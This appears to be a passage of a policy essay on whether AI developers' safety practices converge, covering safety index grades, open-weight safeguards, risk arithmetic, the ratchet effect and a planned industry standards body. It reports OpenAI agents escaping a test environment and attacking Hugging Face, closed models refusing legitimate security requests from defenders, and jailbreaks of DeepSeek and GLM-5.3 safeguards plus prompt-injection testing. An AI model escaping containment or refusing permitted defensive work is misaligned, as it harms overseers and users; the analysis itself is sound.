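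The reviewers could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed on Anthropic's D+ or averaged a B and an F. Some reviewers campaign for stricter control of AI, and a different panel might have been more generous. The institute also reports OpenAI's grade inconsistently, as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

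These faults cast most doubt on the lowest grades. They give less reason to think the leader is safe enough despite its grade, because Anthropic answered the survey and discloses more than any other company in the index. But nobody has a reliable way to convert a letter grade into a probability of disaster.

Anthropic's best reply is that a poor grade for its plans to control future AI is weak evidence of how safe the models it sells today are. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. If the leader improves its safeguards as its models become more capable, the standard for its rivals will rise too.

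The index only weakly supports this hope. In the institute's *AI Safety Index 2024*, Anthropic received a C overall and a D+ for its existential safety strategy. Its overall score had risen by half a point by Winter 2025 but has not risen since, and its existential safety grade is again a D+. Meanwhile, its models learned to find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The reviewers considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so the summer grades do not reflect METR's team inside the company or the delayed training run.

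Those later steps may still be far too small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, also modelled Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. His median estimate is that continuing this practice throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Such forecasts are very uncertain, and Amodei is more optimistic about how soon developers can learn to build AI safely. But if Lifland is even roughly right, every company could match the leader and the world would still be in great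 danger.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Some developers cannot match the leader's safeguards without changing how they release their models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their most capable models private. Customers use those models through the companies' own systems, so the companies can filter requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw a faulty model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where its developer can do none of these things.

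An open-weight developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often reverse that training easily, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI's testers often didn't need to reverse it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by asking a few more times. In a SaferAI test described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks or the potentially dangerous biology tasks.

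Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the model. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying an open release for safety reasons.

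Anthropic restricted its hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and Z.ai did something similar in August. Z.ai's decision is the best evidence that careful practice can reach companies well outside the group that signed the White House accord. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

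In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past Z.ai's built-in safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards switched on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result is consistent with what AISI and SaferAI found in earlier open-weight models.

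Open-weight developers can match the leader more easily on protections that users want, because users have no reason to strip them out. A defence against hijacking is one such protection, unlike the refusals that someone seeking help with a cyberattack would want to remove. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether attackers could hijack the open-weight model GLM-5.2 while it was working as an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. No publicly available attack succeeded. The model also withstood more attempts by CAISI's testers than other open-weight models, though fewer than closed American models.

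Supporters of open models can reply that it would be wrong to demand that everyone reach Anthropic's level by Anthropic's method. In Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for openness is that it prevents concentrated power. If a handful of companies control the only capable models, everyone else depends on their good behaviour. AISI adds that businesses can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and that some safety research requires the weights.

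Those good reasons to have open models are also why some developers will never adopt the leader's safeguards, so they count against the premise. AISI thinks that combining several measures could substantially reduce the risk from open-weight models, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

Other gaps would take very little effort to close. The Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a safety framework, although each could write one without changing its business. The Chinese companies could answer that they follow binding national rules, and that having an unpublished policy isn't the same as having none. Even so, outsiders can't check how close they have come to the standard, and openness is part of that standard.

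### How many months the followers trail

Careless developers would be less worrying if their models stayed many years behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

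Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models lagged the leading models by an average of four months in early 2026. Estimates of the lag depend partly on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the shorter estimates may make open models look better than they are.

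For hacking, AISI estimated in the summer of 2026 that the leading open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All of these estimates count from when a company makes its model available. As Raschka notes, the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably somewhat longer.

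A follower is dangerous from the time its models gain an ability until it has adequate safeguards for that ability. Suppose a company's models learn to carry out serious cyberattacks five months after the leader's models do, but its safeguards lag the leader's by twelve months. Its models are poorly protected for seven months. If it publishes a model's weights during that time, that model stays poorly protected permanently, because a better filter released later won't protect the copies people have already downloaded.

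A more promising version of the premise about timing is that the leader's caution gives everyone else time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. Fasano and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 comparable, so by their assessment the head start lasted about five months.

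Finding a flaw protects people only once the fix reaches their computers. A report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM-5.3 created working attacks on six Firefox releases from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Defenders who use a head start to publish thousands of fixes may therefore also be helping attackers find the flaws, unless users receive the updates quickly.

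In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it was already too late to keep such abilities from malicious people. That goes too far if defenders used the following months well. But a lag of a few months can't permanently replace safeguards, and AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking ability has been getting shorter.

### Five developers and one bad year

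Even a single careless developer can account for most of the danger. Imagine that five developers have yearly chances of causing severe harm of 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 1% and 5%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them causes severe harm in a given year is about 7.9%:

1 − (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.079

The first column of figures in the table shows the results of various improvements if the risks are independent. The other two columns show the results if disasters never happen in the same year, or if they coincide as often as possible.

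| Change | Independent | Never in the same year | Coinciding as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.91% | 8.10% | 5.00% |
| The leader halves its risk to 0.05% | 7.87% | 8.05% | 5.00% |
| The three developers at 1% match the leader | 5.38% | 5.40% | 5.00% |
| The worst developer improves to 1% | 4.04% | 4.10% | 1.00% |
| All five reach 0.1% | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.10% |

When the leader halves its risk, the total risk barely changes. Even if three of its four rivals fully match it, which would look like a success for the race to the top, the total is still 5.4%. The public would be safer if no rival matched the leader but the worst developer became as good as the middle three.

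Disasters might coincide because the companies share a weakness. If all five copied the same faulty test for deception, for example, their models might fail in the same year. In the extreme case, a safer developer fails only when every less safe one does too, and the chance of at least one disaster falls to 5%, the worst developer's rate. But the average number of disasters stays the same, and governments might have to deal with several at once. Widespread copying of the leader could make such coincidences more likely, because every company would then share any flaw in the leader's method.

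The last row also shows why relative and absolute safety differ. If every developer matches the leader and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe event is only 0.5% in a year but about 4.9% over ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on the event. A society might tolerate those odds for a large financial loss but not for a pandemic.

A defender of comparison could object that the example treats every disaster as equally bad. The leader may have the most capable model and the most users, so a disaster there could do more harm. If it would do fifty times as much harm as one at the worst developer, the two developers contribute equally to the expected harm (0.1% × 50 = 5% × 1). The leader's safety would then matter a great deal, but the worst developer would remain just as dangerous as before.

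The leader can also reduce the total by defending people against other companies' models. If its models helped defenders stop a quarter of the harmful events that the other four would otherwise cause, the total would fall from 7.9% to about 6.0%. That reduction is roughly forty times larger than the one the leader achieves by halving its own risk. Stopping half of those events would lower the total about as much as bringing the worst developer's risk down to 1%.

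Helping defenders may be the strongest reason to want a careful company in front, and the vulnerabilities they found with Mythos Preview are evidence for it. However, the safeguards that keep a model from helping attackers can also keep it from helping defenders. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models failed to help it defend itself, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from the writer's own team. In those cases, the defenders relied on an open-weight follower instead. Defence also works better for software, which engineers can repair, than for a new disease.

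### Whether the careless developers are too weak

The one remaining defence of the argument is that careless developers' models can't do much damage. The results are mixed. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding security flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8%, but much worse at turning them into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against 78.0%. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

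The Chinese model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, almost as many as the older Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A careless developer's model can thus be clearly weaker than the best one available and still be nearly as capable as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release a few months earlier.

A weaker model may also be cheap enough to use much more often. AISI found that tasks both models always solved cost $0.28 each with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker could therefore carry out about 45 such tasks with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with Claude. AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

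Blanco cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and writer, who observed that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is the best evidence that the danger is smaller than Anthropic suggests, and Lambert thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer also leaves no record with its developer, so if someone had used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack, investigators might well have been unable to tell which model it was.

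## How being compared changes what developers do

Developers know that graders, journalists and regulators compare them, and they can respond in ways that make them compare better without making anyone safer. A company may focus on safety work that outsiders can see and neglect the rest. It may keep quiet about an achievement so that nobody holds it to that standard later. If several companies lower their standards together, each still looks as careful as its rivals.

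### Effort goes where outsiders are looking

Suppose a company has ten safety engineers. Each engineer working on its refusal filter prevents one unit of harm a year and raises a published score by two points. Each engineer working on sealing off the company's test environments prevents three units of harm a year but leaves the score unchanged. If all ten work on the test environments, they prevent 30 units a year. A company that cares only about its score will put all ten on the filter and prevent 10.

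OpenAI had a gap of this kind in 2026, though not necessarily for this reason. In its summer index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company tested for a wide range of dangers and worked with various outside testers. That edition covered evidence up to 3 June. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

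OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. That looks like an ordinary misjudgement, and there is no sign that OpenAI did less on containment to get a better grade. But a rival that copied the top-ranked company's tests would not have learned how to contain the models being tested.

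The index also leaves out spending on the important work of protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose it. A company could move money from security to published tests and rise in the ranking while its weights became easier to steal.

Outsiders may not know which safety teams a company has. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

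### Late, thin and empty documents

xAI's late card for Grok 4 was not an isolated case in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that Google first published a short model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a longer report only months after the model's release. British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report at all for GPT-4.1.

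Some of these choices may reflect honest differences of method. In that case, the company can usually explain the difference in advance, apply the same rule to all its models, and offer other evidence about the same danger. OpenAI explained its decision by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since the company's reasoning models did better on many tests of ability. That is a fair argument if a report is meant to warn about new abilities, but a weaker one if it is meant to cover misuse, because a less capable model can be easier to abuse. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that year, GPT-4.1 was among those that cooperated more readily with harmful requests.

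Google's case depended partly on the meaning of "deployment", which the lawmakers asked the company to define. The definition matters because a company that calls a public launch a trial can say its duty to report hasn't begun. Delaying the report could be reasonable for a test with fifty users, but it would be hard to defend for a model that anyone can use.

Other documents exist but commit the company to very little. In April 2026, Google added a three-sentence section on governance to its Frontier Safety Framework. The section says that Google has clearly allocated responsibility for managing risks, but doesn't say to whom. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI staff member, points out that the section also doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

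The Future of Life Institute found similar problems elsewhere. xAI's framework of August 2025 set thresholds for dangerous abilities but had no procedure for using them in release decisions. (xAI has another framework that it says complies with California's act, so this may not describe its current practice.) Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The index gave DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral slightly better grades for signing general commitments, although none had a framework of its own and one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

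Comparison can also lead companies to disclose more. In April 2026, a year after the thin model card for Llama 4, Meta published a safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model. Meta and Google DeepMind have disclosed parts of their whistleblowing arrangements, some in response to the institute's survey. When graders find that companies are neglecting something, they can start measuring it, as the car-safety institute did when it began testing the passenger side.

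### When silence pays

A company that publishes an excellent result may regret it when people expect the same result from its next model. Economists call this the ratchet effect. In planned economies, officials often set a factory's next target from its latest output, so a manager who did well received a bonus one year and a harder target the next. Martin Weitzman analysed the problem in 1980 in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

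In a simple version of Weitzman's model, a manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target. Producing one extra unit this year raises next year's target by a fraction *λ* of a unit. If output then returns to its previous path, the increase in the target fades, to *λ*(1 − *λ*) the year after, and so on. With an interest rate *r*, the bonuses lost in later years are worth *bλ* / (*r* + *λ*) today. What remains of the bonus is:

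b − bλ / (r + λ) = b × r / (r + λ)

Suppose the bonus is 100, the interest rate is 10%, and officials add half of any extra output to the next target. The manager keeps 100 × 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17. If targets did not depend on past output, the manager would keep the full 100.

An AI developer can face the same choice. Suppose it has built an unusually good safeguard, and publishing the result would bring it a gain of 10 in reputation and recruits. Customers and critics would then expect the same level of safety from its next three models. Since safeguards can become harder to maintain as models become more capable, meeting that expectation would cost 4 for each release:

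10 − (3 × 4) = −2

Keeping the result to itself brings the developer 0, which is better than publishing it. The developer might do better still by publishing a weaker result than it achieved. If the weaker result brought a gain of 7 and a loss of 2 on each of three later releases, the net gain would be 1. The public would see a modest safeguard and conclude that nobody could do better.

Several changes would make full publication pay better than silence:

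| Change | Value of publishing | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 |
| A government or customer adds a reward of 3 | 13 − 12 = 1 | 0 |
| The next release is exempt from the new expectation | 10 − 8 = 2 | 0 |
| Rivals must reach the same level, which halves the cost to the developer | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 |
| An evaluator has a 25% chance of revealing the result anyway | −2 | −0.25 × 12 = −3 |

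The last row assumes that a company gets no credit for a result someone else reveals, but still has to live up to it. The company then loses either way, but loses less by publishing. A company that cares less about the future is also more likely to publish. If it values each release 10% less than the one before, the later losses come to about 9.8 in today's terms, just below the gain of 10.

These remedies have drawbacks. An exemption encourages openness, but it also lets the company drop the safeguard for one release without criticism. Requiring rivals to match the result seems better because it spreads the safeguard and protects the company that found it, but the rivals may lobby against the requirement or dispute the result.

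No AI developer is publicly known to have hidden a safety achievement for this reason, though one that hid it successfully would leave no public evidence. The closest example concerns danger rather than achievement. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. That does not prove Anthropic acted on the incentive.

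Some evidence points the other way. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking. It had already imposed its strictest security on work with the model in August, when it only suspected that Astra had reached the threshold, and had left many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new requirements. Anthropic published its improved classifiers although the result gave people reason to expect more of it, but in its policy it still promises only to match the first ones.

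Laws that hold companies to their own documents, such as California's, may strengthen the ratchet by discouraging ambitious promises. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), while its older Preparedness Framework continued to cover practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also keeps two documents.

This can also have an innocent explanation. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic as saying that its two documents use "catastrophic risk" in different senses. The one for regulators covers incidents that kill more than fifty people or cause $1 billion of damage, while its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns far more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence. The GovAI analyst still considers separate documents unnecessary, and is glad that Google doesn't seem to have written a separate one.

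### What rivals did after Anthropic's rewrite

Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund feared that others would also lower their commitments after Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the damage was visible by the summer. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

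The changes that companies made after February went in both directions:

| Developer and date | What became stronger | What remained weak or became weaker | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 8 April | Framework covers loss of control as well as weapons and hacking | Less firm on pausing, according to the institute's reviewers | Protections must keep pace with more capable AI |
| Google, 17 April | Earlier thresholds and stronger protection of model weights | Rivals' weaker safeguards can still count in Google's favour | To find less extreme risks sooner |
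| OpenAI, 18 August | Wider monitoring, stricter isolation and a pause in some training | The 2025 clause on rivals was still in its framework | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking abilities |
| xAI | No change known | No link between thresholds and release in the August 2025 framework | None |

Meta's new framework came six weeks after Anthropic's rewrite. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the framework "significantly updated and more rigorous". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* identifies specific catastrophes in each area it covers. The institute's reviewers praised this work but objected that the framework narrows the risks it covers and gives the board no power over releases. Given the timing, Meta could have followed Anthropic on pausing, but six weeks is a short time to rewrite a long policy, so Meta may have made its main decisions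 before February.

Google improved its framework by adding thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, so that it can notice and start managing less extreme risks earlier (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also raised the security level it recommends for models that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. The new level adds protection against dishonest employees and well-resourced criminals, with measures such as background checks and a security team on duty around the clock.

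One of Google's changes is hard to classify as stronger or weaker. For models that could speed up AI research, the September 2025 version required an assessment of safeguards before any "large scale" internal use, while the April version requires one before "high-risk" internal use. A small but dangerous project would now need the assessment, and a large routine one might not.

Both versions let Google take rivals into account. If another company's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. Google had this wording at least five months before Anthropic's rewrite, so the rewrite cannot have caused it. OpenAI added its clause on rivals even earlier, in April 2025. If either company borrowed the idea from Anthropic, it more likely borrowed the broad clause Anthropic adopted in October 2024. But three companies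 under the same competitive pressure could have arrived at similar clauses independently.

OpenAI's changes in August had a much clearer cause. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Staff are expected to stop an activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company attributes these steps to the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra, both of which came shortly before the changes. Axios reports that OpenAI and its rivals were facing increased scrutiny after such incidents, so public pressure may also have contributed.

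New laws could explain some of the other improvements. The institute notes that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The law may have pushed companies to describe their procedures in more detail while competition made them less willing to promise a pause. Interviews with the people who wrote the policies, or the drafts themselves, would be much better evidence of what caused each change than the order of publication.

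### How standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety can decline without the deliberate choice involved in hiding a result or publishing an empty policy. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It is the process by which people come to see an unsafe practice as normal because it has repeatedly had no serious consequences.

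In the years before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers recorded damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage seem tolerable. On 27 January 1986, engineers argued against launching the next morning because cold weather might make the seals fail. NASA should have required proof that the launch was safe, but by then it in effect expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

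Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in *Challenger* and two other disasters, and argue that all four are present at AI companies.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Parallel in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Boeing modified its 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more | Companies in a race see safety tests as delays |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles kept returning safely with damaged seals | A release without a disaster seems to prove that the tests were good enough |
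| Information that does not reach decision-makers | Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX | Developers write, apply and enforce their own frameworks |

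Comparison with rivals can make a shared decline in safety hard to notice. Barkett and colleagues point out that a young industry has no mature standard, so its current practice becomes the baseline. If five developers each let their protection weaken by a tenth every year, their ranking stays the same, but after five years only 59% of the original protection remains (0.9^5). Comparing each developer with its own past would reveal the decline after the first year.

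The main weakness of the argument is its choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure. Suppose 5% of organisations are heading for disaster and all of them have the four features, but so do 90% of the rest. Finding all four features in a company would then raise its estimated chance of disaster from 5% to only about 5.5%. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found such dynamics in every industry it examined, from rail to healthcare. This makes it more likely that AI companies have them too, but if the dynamics are that widespread, they are less likely to help identify which companies are in danger.

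Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Much of their evidence about AI consists of researchers' resignations and revised safety policies, which one would also expect from organisations that are learning, and they write that "consistency is not proof". AI companies also employ large safety teams and discuss these dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did, although they doubt that awareness is enough.

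One proposed way to tell learning from decline is to look at what prompts companies to revise their policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If standards are slipping, revisions should follow competitive events, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched. On this test, OpenAI's August changes look like learning, while Anthropic's February rewrite looks more like decline because its main justification was competition. Google's April version fits both, since it added thresholds and kept its clause about rivals. But there are too few revisions to settle the question, and companies may cite safety when their real motive is commercial.

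OpenAI's treatment of dangerous models shows how hard the two are to separate. Until April 2025, the company said it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune. By the autumn of 2026 it was preparing to release Astra, which it classed as "critical" for hacking. These labels alone don't show that OpenAI lowered its standards, because Astra's describes what the model can do, whereas the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes layers of protection from research to release, including isolated test environments and continued monitoring. If they work, Astra could be safer to release than a less capable model without them.

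### Is an honest lower promise better?

Defenders of a lower standard can argue that a high one does little good if a company will abandon it. Suppose a strict promise would cut a risk by 80%, but the company has only a 30% chance of keeping it under pressure. On average, that promise cuts the risk by 24%. A modest promise that would cut the risk by 40%, and that the company has a 90% chance of keeping, cuts it by 36% on average. Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion about Anthropic's rewrite, preferring honesty about a company's constraints to commitments that it won't follow in practice.

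The modest promise improves protection by 12 percentage points at the company that makes it, but if two rivals respond by weakening their own protection by 10 points each, the loss is larger than the gain, assuming the three companies are equally dangerous. The institute's reviewers want companies to honour a pause as an unconditional commitment, partly because they fear such a response. But the changes after February 2026 do not establish that Anthropic's rewrite caused rivals to weaken their protection.

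A company can limit the damage by stating what it thinks safety requires, even if it won't promise to do it alone. Anthropic did this by keeping its more demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Critics can still judge every developer, including Anthropic, against those recommendations, but a developer that falls short hasn't broken a promise.

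## Setting a floor that does not depend on the leader

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry describe what it thinks safety requires, but no developer has to follow them. A common floor is a minimum that binds every relevant developer, however careful or careless its rivals are. It needs four things that a comparison with the leader cannot supply:

- a level of safety that someone has justified by the size of the risk;
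- a body that decides whether a developer has reached that level;
- coverage of every developer whose models could do the harm;
- a consequence for falling short.

A level justified by risk can be much stricter than the best current practice. If their risks are independent, five developers that all matched a leader's yearly risk of 0.1% would still have about a 4.9% chance of causing severe harm within ten years. Suppose a government decides that the public should bear no more than 1%. Five developers over ten years make 50 developer-years, so each developer's yearly chance *p* must satisfy

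1 − (1 − p)^50 ≤ 0.01

This gives a limit of about 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% that these developers had reached. With ten developers, the limit would be about 0.01%. Nobody can measure such small chances directly, so a regulator would have to turn them into requirements that inspectors can check, such as a maximum failure rate on a test. That takes a lot of judgement, but about harm to the public rather than what rivals do.

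Even a well-chosen floor fails if the law exempts a high-risk company. If four developers each reduced their annual risk of causing severe harm to 0.02%, but the law exempted a fifth with a 5% risk, the chance of severe harm in a year would still be about 5.1%. A weak penalty also undermines the floor, because a company will not buy a $20 million safeguard to avoid a single $1 million fine.

### The standards body that three developers are planning

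In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an American organisation that would examine the most capable models before the public could use them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms.

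The White House drafted an executive order for a body with government involvement. According to Wallstreetcn (2026), a Chinese financial news site that relays reporting by The Information, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it, Google and Anthropic were working on the idea of an AI safety group. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the group's tentative name, abbreviated as SAFA. The group is not known to have launched by 5 December.

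SAFA would write rules on how developers test models before release and report safety incidents, and would decide who is qualified to audit the developers. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or leave that to CAISI, the government's testing centre.

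The plan is weak on the level of safety it would require. Standards based on companies' existing promises would make those promises more precise, but companies promised only what they were willing to offer. Unless SAFA also works out how much risk the public should bear, its minimum will be another comparison between developers.

Certified auditors could decide whether companies meet the standards, and SAFA could refuse to certify auditors with ties to the companies they audit. But three of those companies are creating SAFA. Its planners also discussed METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, although they may not have approached her. METR already assesses Anthropic and OpenAI, so she would be advising the body that certifies METR and its competitors.

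Coverage is the most obvious gap. The planners had not settled who could join, and they expected the first assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models. Those developers could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. But a company that dislikes the idea may decline to take part. Gold (2026) reports in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

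The planners also haven't said what SAFA could do to a company that failed. FINRA's power comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules. An expelled firm generally can no longer do that business, whereas a developer expelled from a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models. SAFA's certificate would matter more if cloud providers, insurers or government buyers required it.

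### Amodei's principles and OpenAI's request

Amodei does not think voluntary bodies are enough. In his November essay he argues that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, since one company that defects can endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants federal law to require:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
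2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine every frontier model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, for example through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
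5. The law also moderates how fast AI advances across the industry.

Anthropic's earlier draft bill, which Politico published in October, was considerably weaker. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its terms.

| | SAFA, as reported in September | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
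|---|---|---|---|
| **Level** | Not set; partly drawn from existing promises | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | "Unacceptable risk to the public", without a figure |
| **Who decides** | Auditors it certifies, and perhaps SAFA itself | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | Government, through a defined administrative process |
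| **Coverage** | Undecided | Frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| **Consequence** | Not set out | Court order blocking the model | Government can block release, training or internal use |

The draft bill comes closest to stating a level, but the word "imminent" greatly narrows it. A model with a 1% yearly chance of killing a million people would cause an expected 10,000 deaths a year, yet a court might not consider the danger imminent. Under the draft, the court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

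The draft also let evaluators certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects such auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. That competition would weaken the audits that are supposed to keep developers from lowering their safety standards.

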